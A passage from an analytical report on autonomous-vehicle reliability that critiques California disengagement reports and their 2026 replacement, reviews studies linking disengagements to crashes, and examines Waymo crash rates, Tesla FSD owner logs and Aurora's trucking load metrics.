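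Reported miles per disengagement may also stay flat even as the software improves. When a company judges that its cars can manage an area, it can move them from testing to commercial service, and the reports no longer count those miles. For example, a company might drive a million test miles on familiar streets, with a disengagement every 50,000 miles, and 200,000 miles in a new city, with one every 2,000. It would report 120 disengagements in 1.2 million miles, or one every 10,000. If it opened a commercial service on the familiar streets the next year and tested only in the new city, its reported figure would fall to one every 2,000 miles, even though the software was as good as before.

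Something similar probably happened with Waymo. The company told California's regulator of passenger services that in November 2025 the DMV had approved its plans to extend commercial service to San Diego, Sacramento and other parts of the state, and to use a new vehicle, the Ojai. Some of Waymo's 2025 test miles were presumably preparation for these changes. Waymo counted 170.7 million miles nationwide without a human driver by the end of 2025, so its Californian test cars were by then a small and unusual part of its driving.

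In *An update on Waymo disengagements in California*, Waymo (2019) wrote that new territory and new skills bring new disengagements, that these are "actually a good thing", and that it deliberately looks for challenging places to drive. In the same post, it cited a halving of its disengagement rate as a sign that the cars were getting better. By this reasoning, Waymo could attribute a higher rate to harder driving and still cite a lower one as progress, so no rate could count against the company.

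Waymo's statement about the 2020 reports is more convincing because it accompanied the company's best figure to date. Waymo said the reports had limited value for judging its system. It argued that a year's disengagement rate couldn't predict real-world performance because its tests used different vehicles, software, places and objectives. Crowe quoted the statement alongside the table that ranked Waymo first.

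Nuro's drop from 2,044 miles per disengagement to 646 is hard to interpret for the same reason. Consumer Watchdog, which was campaigning against a ballot measure on Uber's legal liability, cited the figures as evidence that Nuro was not ready to carry passengers. The drop is far too large to be chance. But Nuro was preparing a new robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, and by Waymo's reasoning, disengagements would rise in such a year. The totals are consistent with either that explanation or worse software.

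### Objections to the reports

Companies wrote their own reports. The DMV enforced the duty to file, but the accuracy of the reports was less certain. It moved to suspend Pegasus Technology Holdings, which sent no report for 2023. Cruise, AutoX and Mercedes-Benz all reported no disengagements for that year, and The Robot Report could not find out why. Cruise had driven about 2.6 million test miles. It had the best disengagement figure of any large operator for 2022, but lost its permits in October 2023 after one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian.

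Companies also had leeway in what they counted as a disengagement. A safety driver may take over because she thinks the car is about to make a mistake, and a simulation may later suggest that it would not have made one. According to The Robot Report, some companies might report such a case while others might leave it out. In 2023, safety drivers decided to take over in 191 of Waymo's 212 disengagements, and the system initiated the other 21.

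Even the DMV has defined disengagements inconsistently. The regulation limited them to technical failures and cases where safety required a takeover, but the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for abolishing the reports described the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. A company that followed that description would have reported far more disengagements than one that read the regulation as Waymo did.

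Companies also chose where to test. In 2017 Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, stressed that his cars were driving in dense city traffic, while other companies used quieter roads. Some companies held permits for different reasons. IEEE Spectrum noted that only Waymo and Cruise ran large, general-purpose test programmes in the early years. In 2020 Toyota reported a disengagement every 2.4 miles and Mercedes one every 26, compared with Waymo's one every 29,945, but the Toyota and Mercedes figures may come from experiments that were not meant to resemble a taxi service. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the rate mixes the system's behaviour with the test conditions, and that a fair comparison would have to match both the roads and the way companies record events.

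The count also ignored severity. Swerving to save a cyclist counted the same as switching off the system after a harmless sensor fault. The engineer and writer Brad Templeton, in *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*, called disengagements "a messy statistic" partly for this reason. Discussing the 2016 reports with IEEE Spectrum, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, asked whether Waymo's cars could have dealt with some of the failures by pulling over on their own. A driverless car that can't do so is much more worrying, because a failure could endanger a passenger rather than just strand one.

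The California DMV said in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024) that the disengagement reports were not meant for comparing companies or drawing broad conclusions about the technology. The best defence of the reports is that the public had nothing better. Claims Journal (2020) called them a selective snapshot but also the only standardized measure available in the United States, and Crowe reached much the same view a year later. Other states had attracted testing partly by not requiring such disclosures.

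That defence holds for large changes within one company. Cruise's miles per disengagement rose about 500-fold between 2016 and 2020. A move to easier streets is unlikely to explain most of that rise, because Cruise was already testing in dense traffic by 2017. A stricter idea of what was "reportable" (Cruise's word) may explain some of it. The defence is much weaker for smaller differences, such as Zoox's threefold lead over Waymo in 2025 or Waymo's modest gain since 2022, because routes and reporting habits could easily produce them.

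### What replaced the reports in 2026

California approved regulations on April 28, 2026, that replaced mandatory disengagement reports with new reporting requirements. According to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), monthly reporting began on August 26, and the first quarterly reports were due by September 30.

| Permit | Takeovers after a system failure | Immobilizations | Hard braking | Miles | Frequency |
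|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Monthly |
| Driverless testing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Monthly |
| Commercial deployment | Level 3 only | Yes | No | Yes | Quarterly |

Companies must also report crashes under every permit. Since July, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a car appears to break a traffic law, and the company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours.

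The closest successor to a disengagement is a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", a malfunction in the software or elsewhere in the vehicle that stops the car from reliably doing its share of the driving. A company reports one when a test driver takes over in response. The DMV says it made the change because the old figures gave no meaningful insight into safety. It also says stakeholders had asked for the new measure to avoid reporting routine deactivations unrelated to safety.

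The new trigger is narrower in one way, because it requires a malfunction. Suppose a car with every sensor working misjudges a cyclist's speed and begins to turn across her path, and the safety driver brakes. The old rule counted this takeover because safety required it. Under the new rule, the company has to decide whether a misjudgment by working software is a malfunction. If companies decide that it isn't, reported disengagements will fall even if the cars drive no better, and the new figures won't be comparable with the old ones.

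The new rules address other criticisms. The California DMV regulations explicitly require companies to report a failure whatever a later simulation predicts, so companies can no longer omit one because of a favourable replay. Each entry needs a time, a cause and coordinates precise to about ten metres. Hard braking has a numerical definition, which leaves less to a driver's judgment. The car must lose at least 3 metres per second of speed while slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared for half a second or longer. Hard braking counts only on roads with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more, which excludes many city streets.

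The most useful change for forecasting driverless trips is that commercial services must now report immobilizations, in which a car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve or drive it. According to the Assembly's paper, the DMV previously learned of these from news reports and social media. Each entry states how long the car was stuck, whether remote staff tried to help, and how it eventually moved. Combined with the mileage reports, these entries should let readers calculate miles per immobilization for a service that carries paying passengers. Remote advice that gets a car moving again is still not counted.

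The last disengagement reports end in November 2025 and the new monthly filings start in August 2026, which leaves about eight months without public figures on takeovers in testing. Companies may mark parts of the new filings as confidential business information, so anyone who requests the filings under California's public records law may receive only a redacted version.

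## What studies found about the causes of disengagements and their link to crashes

California's disengagement reports gave researchers more than a decade of public data on self-driving cars under test. Studies have used the data to examine whether disengagements became rarer, what caused them and whether they predicted crashes. The reports and the studies cover takeovers by safety drivers but not remote assistance.

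### Early studies of totals

Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016) analysed the first batch of reports, from September 2014 to November 2015. According to Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, they found a strong correlation between self-driving miles and accidents, and concluded that drivers who trusted the car less took over sooner. Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018) added another year of reports and found one accident for every 178 disengagements. According to the review in Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021), *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) studied 42 crashes from 2014 to 2016 and found that 23 percent of them involved a disengagement and that 0.8 percent of disengagements led to a crash.

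A correlation between total disengagements and total crashes is weak evidence that the two are linked, because a company that drives more miles will have more of both even if they are unrelated. The ratio of one accident to 178 disengagements is also ambiguous. Safety drivers may have prevented many crashes by taking over, or most takeovers may have happened when no crash was likely.

### A model that follows each car

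From December 2017, companies had to give the date of each disengagement instead of a monthly total. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, used these dates to follow 482 cars from four companies until November 2019. Their recurrent-event model is of a kind that engineers use for machines that fail, go back to work and may fail again. For each car, it assumes that

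λᵢ(*t*) = λ₀(*t*) × *x*ᵢ(*t*)

Here λᵢ(*t*) is the expected number of disengagements for car *i* on day *t*, *x*ᵢ(*t*) is the distance it drove that day in thousands of miles, and λ₀(*t*) is the fleet's disengagement rate per thousand miles. Companies reported each car's mileage by month, so Hong and colleagues spread it evenly over the days. They then looked for the curve λ₀ that made the recorded disengagement dates most probable, given each car's mileage. Miles driven by cars without any disengagements lower the estimated rate.

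For example, at a rate of 0.1 disengagements per thousand miles, a car that drives 2,000 miles in a month would average 0.2 disengagements and have an 82 percent chance of having none. If the cars have fewer disengagements than expected in later months, the fitted curve falls.

Hong and colleagues tried three standard formulas for the curve and a more flexible one, called a spline, that can follow bumps in the data. In all four, *t* counts days since December 1, 2017, so a falling curve shows that the fleet improved over time, not that each car learned from its own miles. Treating the fleet as one system seems reasonable, since cars of the same company differed little in a statistical test that accounted for mileage.

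| Company | Cars | Test miles | Disengagements | Rate per 1,000 miles, start | Rate per 1,000 miles, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710,136 | 224 | about 0.1 | about 0.05 |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,278,661 | 154 | about 0.2 | about 0.05 |
| Pony.ai | 23 | 190,871 | 43 | about 10 | about 0.1 |
| Zoox | 32 | 97,780 | 58 | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |

Waymo's 224 disengagements agree with the roughly 110 a year in its official reports. Under the exponential model, 99.7 percent of 5-mile trips would have no disengagement even at Zoox's disengagement rate, which was the highest at the end of the period.

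The evidence of improvement is strongest for Cruise. Subtracting its official 2018 figures from the two-year totals leaves 68 disengagements in about 831,000 miles for the second year, or one every 12,200 miles, compared with one every 5,205 miles in the first. Waymo improved less steadily. The fitted formula implies that its disengagement rate rose slightly for about eight months, from 0.08 to 0.09 per thousand miles, before falling to just under 0.06.

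Pony.ai's hundredfold improvement is much less certain. All its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove only about ten miles a day, so a few events produced the very high starting rate. Zoox's rate showed no trend, but 58 disengagements are too few to rule out a modest one.

Hong and colleagues had no data on speed, vehicle model or whether a car was on a busy street or a freeway. Their statistical model adjusts for how far the cars drove but not for how hard the driving was, so a company could lower its estimated disengagement rate by moving its tests to easier roads.

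### Why the cars disengaged

Self-driving software has to recognise what is around the car (perception), guess what other road users will do (prediction), choose a path (planning) and steer, brake and accelerate along it (control). Researchers have used the short explanations that companies gave for each disengagement to try to work out which of these tasks fails most often.

Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020) used reports up to November 2018. They attributed 35 percent of disengagements to planning, 26 percent to hardware and software faults, 21 percent to perception and 7 percent to control, according to Song and colleagues. The remaining 11 percent had other causes, such as weather and other road users.

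Ward analysed 6,584 disengagements from the 2023 reports and found only 312 different descriptions among them, because companies reused their own templates. One program scored each description on ten groups of related words, and a second sorted the descriptions into eight clusters, which Ward named based on their most common words. The largest cluster held 54 percent of the disengagements, including 1,926, or 29 percent of the year's total, that he attributed to wrong predictions leading to an unsatisfactory path.

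The programs may have partly sorted the reports by company style. The words "pedal" and "pressed" each appear 76 times in one cluster, 25 times in another and never in the other six, which suggests a template more than a shared cause. Some templates also give very little detail, such as one that lists the root cause as "object, lane detection or other issue". Anderberg and Olsson tried to turn reports up to 2022 into simulated test scenarios, but according to Ward, they found that many lacked the information needed to reconstruct what had happened.

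Counting reports also gives the most weight to the companies whose cars disengaged most. Waymo drove about 3.7 million test miles in the 2023 reporting year but accounted for 212 of the 6,584 disengagements, or 3 percent. Ward's breakdown therefore provides little information about the cars closest to driverless service.

The same problem affects findings about who ended self-driving mode. People initiated 25 percent of the disengagements in Boggs and colleagues' sample, 80 percent in Zhang, Yang and Zhou's later study of reports up to 2020, and 90 percent of Waymo's in 2023. A change in which companies filed the most reports could explain much of this variation.

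Ward also cites Boggs and colleagues as finding that cars were less likely to disengage on streets than on freeways, and he takes this as a sign that cities pose fewer unforeseen problems. The reports can't support that conclusion because they don't show how many miles the cars drove on each type of road. Song and colleagues describe the same study as an analysis of whether the system or a person initiated each disengagement, so the finding may concern only who initiated disengagements rather than how likely they were.

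Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, name perception and classification errors as the main technical failures. But they pool disengagement reports with federal crash reports, and the two record different kinds of events. The failure categories also overlap. If a car wrongly predicts that a cyclist will stop and plans a path across her lane, one researcher might classify the error as one of prediction and another as one of planning.

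Data from inside the software would be better evidence. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data on failures of the whole system, such as disengagements, from data on errors in one component. It cites Pan and colleagues (2024), who used a simulator to record detection errors and how these spread to other parts of the system. Researchers outside the companies rarely have such data from real cars.

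The free-text reports support the rough conclusion that planning failures have caused at least as many disengagements as perception failures. This matters for driverless services because a remote worker can often help a car that detects an obstacle but can't plan a way around it. Remote advice is less useful when the car hasn't detected the obstacle and so doesn't request help.

### Do fewer disengagements mean fewer crashes?

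Song and colleagues read reports of 168 California crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the car had been driving itself until the collision or until a disengagement shortly before it. Only 24 percent, about 40 crashes, included a disengagement. In about two-thirds of those, the collision was the next event after the disengagement, so the takeover probably came too late.

In the other 76 percent, the crash happened without a disengagement. Rear-end collisions made up 62 percent of all the crashes, and in 41 percent the self-driving car had stopped. A car waiting at a red light can be hit from behind even if its software rarely disengages, although a car that brakes unnecessarily makes such a crash more likely.

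The two largest test fleets also had very different crash rates. Cruise had 67 crashes per million test miles, about 4.5 times Waymo's 15. In Hong and colleagues' data, which cover only the last two of those years, Cruise's disengagement rate was only about 1.4 times Waymo's. Cruise had the higher rate of both, but the difference in disengagement rates would have poorly predicted the difference in crash rates. Cruise tested mainly in San Francisco and Waymo mainly in quieter cities to the south, which may explain much of the difference in crashes.

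Changes over time don't show a clear link either. In 2019, companies drove 43 percent of the five years' test miles and had 43 percent of the crashes, so the crash rate that year was about the same as the five-year average. Yet Hong and colleagues estimated that disengagement rates at Waymo and Cruise were falling. The overall crash rate might have stayed level because more of the driving took place in San Francisco, but the totals don't show whether that was the reason.

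A safety driver's behavior can also move disengagements and crashes in opposite directions. Taking over at the first sign of trouble adds disengagements and prevents crashes. If the driver learns to trust the car and waits longer to step in, disengagements will fall, but the risk of a crash may rise.

### Cruise's crash in October 2023

In October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian and probably made the injuries worse, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Cruise lost its California permits and stopped driverless operations that month.

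Its disengagement figures for 2022 were the best of any large operator and contained no sign of the problem. Because people are so rarely thrown in front of cars, figures from testing could hardly have shown how a driverless car would behave afterward.

Teoh and colleagues of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counted 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars from July 2021 to December 2024 that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Of these, 38 happened in 2023, when Waymo had 16. They judged that the Cruise car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22 percent of its crashes, compared with 16 percent for Waymo. They could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because only Waymo had published the mileage they needed. Cruise's higher count in 2023 may reflect more driving, harder streets or worse software.

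### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes crash rates for its driverless cars in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles there without a human driver.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
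| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the benchmark rate. All the rates include crashes that were someone else's fault.

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with federal regulators. It bases the benchmark for human drivers on police records and traffic volumes in the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also adjusts for the estimated 32 percent that people never report to the police.

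The comparison is limited because the benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that the cars drive better than a careful person. Waymo's cars also drive many miles empty, so fewer people are at risk in a crash.

Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving Level 4 vehicles and judged which ones a person would have reported, rather than estimating how many human crashes go unreported. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, or all three discussed the case. That left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower overall and 81 percent lower for crashes with injuries or deaths. The researchers'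 judgments were subjective, and the mileage came from Waymo. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

Waymo's injury-crash rate in San Francisco is much lower than the human rate by both of the methods compared here, but the exact difference is uncertain because it depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues, who used the whole urban area and did not correct for unreported crashes, put it at 1.27. Waymo's rate is 90 percent lower than the human rate by its own method and about 76 percent lower by theirs.

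Older studies were much less favourable partly because they also counted crashes differently. Banerjee and colleagues concluded in 2018 that self-driving cars crashed 15 to 4,000 times as often per mile as human drivers. But California required companies to report crashes that caused any damage at all, and Teoh and colleagues thought an ordinary driver might have reported only 22 percent of the crashes they reviewed. If the same share applied to Waymo's test crashes in 2015–2019, the rate would fall from 15 per million miles to about 3, compared with 4.4 for American passenger cars in 2018. However, Waymo's test cars had safety drivers who could prevent some crashes.

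Waymo's later record also shows that a company can have a low crash rate without a record number of miles per disengagement. Its test cars averaged fewer miles per disengagement in 2025 than in 2020, and fewer than Zoox's, while its driverless cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. It is still unknown whether a fleet with fewer disengagements would crash even less, because no other American company has published enough driverless mileage for a comparison.

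A low crash rate is also a poor measure of how many trips need human help. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, about one 5-mile trip in 300,000 would involve one. Waymo's cars in California recently stopped for remote assistance about 7,000 times as often, and remote workers may have lowered the crash rate by helping to prevent some collisions.

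## Records that count whole trips: Tesla owners' logs and Aurora's trucks

Two public records count whole trips, so they come closer to a trip completion rate than crash rates or miles per disengagement do, although neither covers robotaxis. Tesla owners log their drives with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, including when they took over from the driver's seat. Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, has published the share of its loads that needed no help from people in or beside the truck. Its figures leave out remote assistance.

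### How owners log their drives

Elias Martinez runs the FSD Community Tracker, which he developed with help from a Canadian Tesla driver. Owners mark problems on the car's screen as they happen and upload the entries later, according to Fortune (2025). The top contributors get a public mention each week.

Under the FSD Community Tracker's rules, a disengagement occurs when the driver has to turn the wheel, brake or press the accelerator hard, for example because the car drifted out of its lane, slowed too late, or braked for no reason with traffic close behind. Lightly tapping the accelerator or using the scroll wheel or turn signal doesn't count. A drive can therefore be recorded as free of disengagements even if the owner used these controls to prompt the car several times, though an empty robotaxi would have no driver to do so.

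The logs give two measures of trips, the share of drives with no critical disengagement and the share with no disengagement of any kind. Dominik Roth extracted the data behind the tracker's charts for a 2026 blog post. The table below summarises his monthly series for the first, more lenient measure, with every month weighted equally.

| Year | Drives with no critical disengagement, average month | Lowest month | Highest month |
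|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (from February) | 84.0% | 61.9% (February) | 90.9% (December) |
| 2023 | 90.1% | 82.2% (November) | 95.2% (March) |
| 2024 | 94.2% | 91.1% (September) | 96.7% (June) |
| 2025 | 94.6% | 88.6% (August) | 99.2% (December) |
| 2026 (to May) | 98.5% | 97.7% (March) | 99.1% (January) |

The share first passed 95 percent in March 2023, then fell back below it for most of a year. It rose above 95 percent several more times before falling below 90 percent in July and August 2025. From September 2025 to May 2026, it was at least 95 percent every month.

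The stricter measure is available by software version, for versions from 2024 to mid-2026. It covers owners who had logged at least 50 miles.

| Version | No critical disengagement | No disengagement at all | Miles per critical disengagement, all roads | Miles per critical disengagement, city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | 92.2% | 57.0% | 177 | 121 |
| 12.5 | 93.2% | 74.0% | 273 | 129 |
| 13.2 | 96.5% | 80.2% | 444 | 217 |
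| 14.1 | 99.8% | 84.1% | 9,263 | 4,109 |
| 14.2 | 98.9% | 83.1% | 1,642 | 696 |
| 14.3 | 99.0% | 64.5% | 1,750 | 853 |

Version 13.2, which owners were using by January 2025, was the first to exceed 95 percent on the lenient measure, but no version has come near that on the strict one. Owners using version 14.3 took over at least once on more than a third of their drives, though they judged that only one drive in a hundred involved danger.

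These drives are much longer than robotaxi rides. Solving the constant-rate formula for trip length gives the miles per disengagement times −ln *P*. For version 14.2, that is 1,642 × 0.011, or about 18 miles, roughly four times the average Waymo ride in California. The other versions give 14 to 19 miles. By the same formula, owners of cars with 14.2 took over about once every 100 miles for any reason. A 5-mile trip would then have had about a 95 percent chance of no disengagement with 14.2 and about 88 percent with 14.3. These estimates are too high if owners often take over at the start or end of a drive, for instance to park, because a short trip has as many starts and ends as a long one.

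### The version 14 episode

Tesla first gave version 14.1 of its driving software to a small group of early-access owners in the autumn of 2025. Miles per critical disengagement rose 21-fold over version 13.2, then fell by more than four-fifths with version 14.2, which critics called a collapse. Over the same period, the share of drives with no critical disengagement fell only from 99.8 to 98.9 percent.

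Roth's text gives a peak of 9,300 city miles, while others reported 4,109. The code for his charts lists 9,263 miles for all roads and 4,109 for cities, so he mislabeled the all-roads figure as city miles.

The share of drives with a critical disengagement rose about 5.5-fold, from 0.2 to 1.1 percent, and miles per critical disengagement fell by almost the same factor. Roth treats the steady share of clean drives as a sign that the software had not got worse, but when nearly every drive is clean, even a large change in the failure rate barely moves that share. A fivefold increase in critical disengagements would matter to a fleet manager, even though it would have little effect on a forecast about 95 percent of trips.

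Roth tested three explanations for the drop. The first was that Tesla had released 14.2 with a 30-day free trial for about 1.5 million cars, and people new to the system might take over more readily. He rejected this explanation because the results for owners who had logged at least 50 miles differed from those for all owners by no more than half a percentage point on any version.

His figures don't justify that. On 14.1, the share of drives with a critical disengagement was 0.2 percent among the 50-mile group but 0.6 percent among all owners. On 14.2, it was 1.1 percent for both. The share nearly doubled among all owners, which means much of the peak depended on which owners were counted. Fifty miles is also only about three average drives, too few to make someone experienced.

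To test whether the software had got worse, Roth compared individual owners' results across versions. He recovered records for 387 owners, but only 17 had usable figures for both version 13 and version 14. Their share of drives with no critical disengagement rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points, and 12 of the 17 improved or held steady. This is decent evidence that version 14 as a whole was no worse than version 13. It can't show whether 14.2 was worse than 14.1, because it pools all the version 14 releases. The 17 are also an unusual group, as Roth acknowledges. The database leaves the share blank for an owner who had no critical disengagement on a version, so all 17 had at least one on each version.

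Roth's preferred explanation is that 14.1 had too little data. A single critical disengagement soon after a version's release can halve its average, and the first releases of version 14 had few drives and extreme results. He says the confidence interval for 14.1 is very wide, but the one in his code runs only from 9,138 to 9,388 miles. An interval that narrow would require about 21,000 critical disengagements, or nearly 200 million miles of driving. Electrek described the whole dataset in 2025 as hundreds of thousands of miles, so the interval doesn't measure the uncertainty in the rate.

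Chance alone is unlikely to explain the peak. Even if it rested on the least possible evidence, one critical disengagement in 9,263 miles, the rate later seen with version 14.2 would have produced between five and six on average over that distance. At that rate, the chance of seeing one or none is about 2 percent. The early testers probably also drove on easier roads or were slower to take over. Roth describes their drives as unusually clean.

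His claim about the longer trend is better supported. Version 14 settled at roughly 1,600 to 2,000 miles per critical disengagement, with 1,950 in June 2026. That is about four times the figure for version 13.2, rather than the five to eight times he states. It also exceeds the 800 to 1,200 miles that Electrek had expected.

He also reports that 76 percent of owners' records for version 14 contain no critical disengagement. He takes this as a sign that the software is so reliable that the metric is becoming hard to compute, but it may mostly reflect how few drives people logged. If one drive in a hundred has a critical disengagement, an owner who logs 27 drives has a 76 percent chance of recording none.

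Roth did find one real decline, in version 14.3.2. Owners reported cars braking for no reason and making navigation errors, and the share of drives with no disengagement fell sharply among both 50-mile owners and newcomers. Critical disengagements did not become more common. Roth blames a rewrite of the compiler, the program that turns the driving software into instructions for the car's computer, and says performance was already recovering in 14.3.3.

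Better record-keeping might explain part of the fall. Roth reports that the same version added a way to log the reasons for disengagements. According to Tesla's release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5*, drivers are asked to choose a reason on the main screen after taking over. This prompt could remind owners to log minor takeovers they would otherwise forget.

### Who keeps the logs, and where they drive

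The 387 owners are volunteers in North America, mostly experienced and keen. Tesla had about 1.5 million monthly FSD users in the second quarter of 2026, according to Basenor's *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles* (2026), so the tracker covers about one user in 3,900.

Owners also choose when to turn the system on, so the log may be missing the hardest miles. Tesla admits to the same problem in *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators. The company says it cannot adjust its fleet-wide figures for weather, traffic density or time of day, all of which may affect when people use the system.

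The rate of critical disengagements varies widely by state. Roth's figures show one every 2,524 miles in Texas, every 345 in California and every 80 in Oregon. At those rates, about 99 percent of 18-mile drives in Texas would have no critical disengagement, compared with 95 percent in California and 80 percent in Oregon. The figures for smaller states may rest on only a few critical disengagements, but a few more Texans among the volunteers could raise the national average without any change in the software.

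The direction of any bias from drivers' own judgment is harder to tell, since some owners take over sooner than others. The logs also don't show what the car would have done if the driver hadn't stepped in, which a robotaxi company would want to know. The tracker is therefore better evidence of large changes over several years than of small changes between software versions, when the mix of drivers may change as much as the software.

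### Tesla's own claims

For years Tesla announced improvement factors without publishing the mileage figures behind them. In September 2024 it said version 12.5.2 had roughly tripled the miles between "necessary interventions". Electrek asked what the baseline was, since Tesla had never published one. At the time, the tracker showed 35 miles per critical disengagement for 12.5.2, over about 2,500 miles, compared with 174 for the 12.5.1 releases. That early figure turned out to be as misleading as the one for 14.1, but it was too low rather than too high, since the 12.5 versions together ended up at 273 miles.

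The following month Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that FSD would "soon exceed 10,000 miles between critical interventions", Fortune (2024) reported. The tracker's average in June 2026 was about a fifth of that. In January 2025, according to Fortune (2025), Musk praised a chart of the tracker's data in which highway miles per critical intervention rose from 85 with version 12.5 to 724 with version 13.2. Roth's totals for the same versions on all roads show a smaller rise, from 273 to 444 miles.

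Tesla's most detailed test results come from six European cities, where its trained drivers covered fixed routes between June and November 2025. Each route passes hundreds of junctions, crossings, traffic lights and similar features, and the car fails a test if the driver has to take over to keep it safe or legal. The cars passed 99 percent of about 233,000 tests.

A 99 percent pass rate per junction is far from completing 99 percent of trips without help. The drivers completed 611 runs, averaging about 23 miles, and the cars failed 2,267 tests, or 3.7 per run. If each failure was a separate takeover and they fell at random, only about one run in 40 would have had no takeovers. That estimate may be too low, because some takeovers may have counted against two features, such as a junction and its traffic light. Tesla also deliberately chose routes with many difficult spots, so ordinary trips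 would go much better.

### Streaks of 10,000 miles and more

Some owners report runs without an intervention that would be almost impossible at the tracker's average rates. The best known is David Moss, a laser-scanner salesman from Tacoma, Washington. He passed 10,000 miles without an intervention in December 2025 and soon afterwards rode 2,732 miles from Los Angeles to the South Carolina coast in under three days. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD takes owner on a 20,000+ mile joy ride* (2026) says his streak ended at 12,961 miles in January, when snow in rural Wisconsin forced him to take over. He started a new streak, crossed Canada, and passed 20,000 miles in July 2026 with the help of several co-drivers.

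Moss has good records. A separate database, run by the Tesla enthusiast Omar Qazi, takes disengagements directly from the car instead of relying on the owner to log them. Since June, Tesla's software has also displayed a running count that returns to zero when the driver brakes, jerks the wheel or cancels navigation. This count is stricter than the tracker in one respect, because even an unnecessary touch of the brake resets it. Teslarati's list of what resets the count does not include the accelerator.

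If Moss's car had needed a takeover every 100 miles, like the average car with 14.2, his chance of driving even 1,000 miles without one would have been about one in 22,000. His drives must differ from the average. One possible reason is that crossing a continent involves long stretches of highway. Another is that a driver with 20,000 miles at stake has a reason to wait out an awkward moment that another owner would end by tapping the brake.

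If a test was chosen in advance, 25,000 miles without an intervention would support a claim of at least 8,300 miles per intervention, by the rule of three for tests without failures. Moss's run wasn't chosen in advance. He became famous because it was long, and the thousands of owners whose streaks ended in the first week did not make the news.

A much bigger claim appeared in August 2026, when Basenor, which sells Tesla accessories, wrote that Tesla had announced on August 10 that FSD could drive over 25,000 miles between driver interventions. Read literally, that would be an average for the whole fleet. The only source Basenor lists is a post from Qazi's account three weeks after that date, announcing a milestone in total mileage.

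The 25,000-mile figure almost certainly refers to Moss. Internet Info Agency's *Tesla Owner Sets New Record* (2026), also dated August 10, reported that he had just become the first owner to pass 25,000 miles without an intervention. Tesla had publicised him before, in *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026). The figure is also hard to believe as a fleet-wide rate. Basenor estimates that owners were driving about 35 million miles a day with the system, so one intervention every 25,000 miles would mean only 1,400 a day worldwide. At the tracker's June rate, critical interventions alone would number about 18,000 a day. The 25,000 miles are therefore most likely one car's longest run on Tesla's counter, with more than one person taking turns to supervise.

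Basenor's *Tesla FSD Hits 100,000 Miles for One Owner* (2026) contains a different mistake, which is to count each mile driven by hand as a disengagement. The owner drove 382 of 100,000 miles by hand, and the article divides 100,000 by 382 to get a disengagement every 262 miles. But those 382 miles could have been one long detour or a thousand short takeovers. The figures give the share of miles the software drove, 99.6 percent, but not the number of trips that needed a person.

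### Aurora's share of loads

Aurora's measure is the closest thing to a trip completion rate that a self-driving company has published about itself. Its trucks carry freight between Dallas and Houston, and until April 2025 they had a safety driver on board. The company wanted to know how often it would have to send someone out to a truck once it ran without a driver.

Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2025) defines the company's measure, the Autonomy Performance Indicator, as the percentage of miles that needed no support from the person on board or anyone else on site. Miles driven with remote advice count as successes. Miles on which someone did help also count if Aurora's engineers later decide, partly from simulations, that the truck could have managed without help. A load scores 100 percent only if it needed no on-site support under these rules.

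Measured by miles, Aurora had already reached 99 percent at the end of 2023. It then focused on whole loads, where it was much further behind because a load fails the measure if even one mile needs on-site support. By late October 2024, Aurora put the share of loads without such support at over 80 percent and expected about 90 percent at launch. By May 2025, the company had hauled about 11,000 loads over three million miles, an average of about 270 miles per load. The last two columns below use that distance and the constant-rate model.

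| Loads counted | Without required on-site support | Implied miles between such support | Equivalent for 5-mile trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024, all | 79% | about 1,200 | 99.6% |
| The same quarter without its first two weeks | 88% | about 2,100 | 99.8% |
| First quarter of 2025, all | 88% | about 2,100 | 99.8% |
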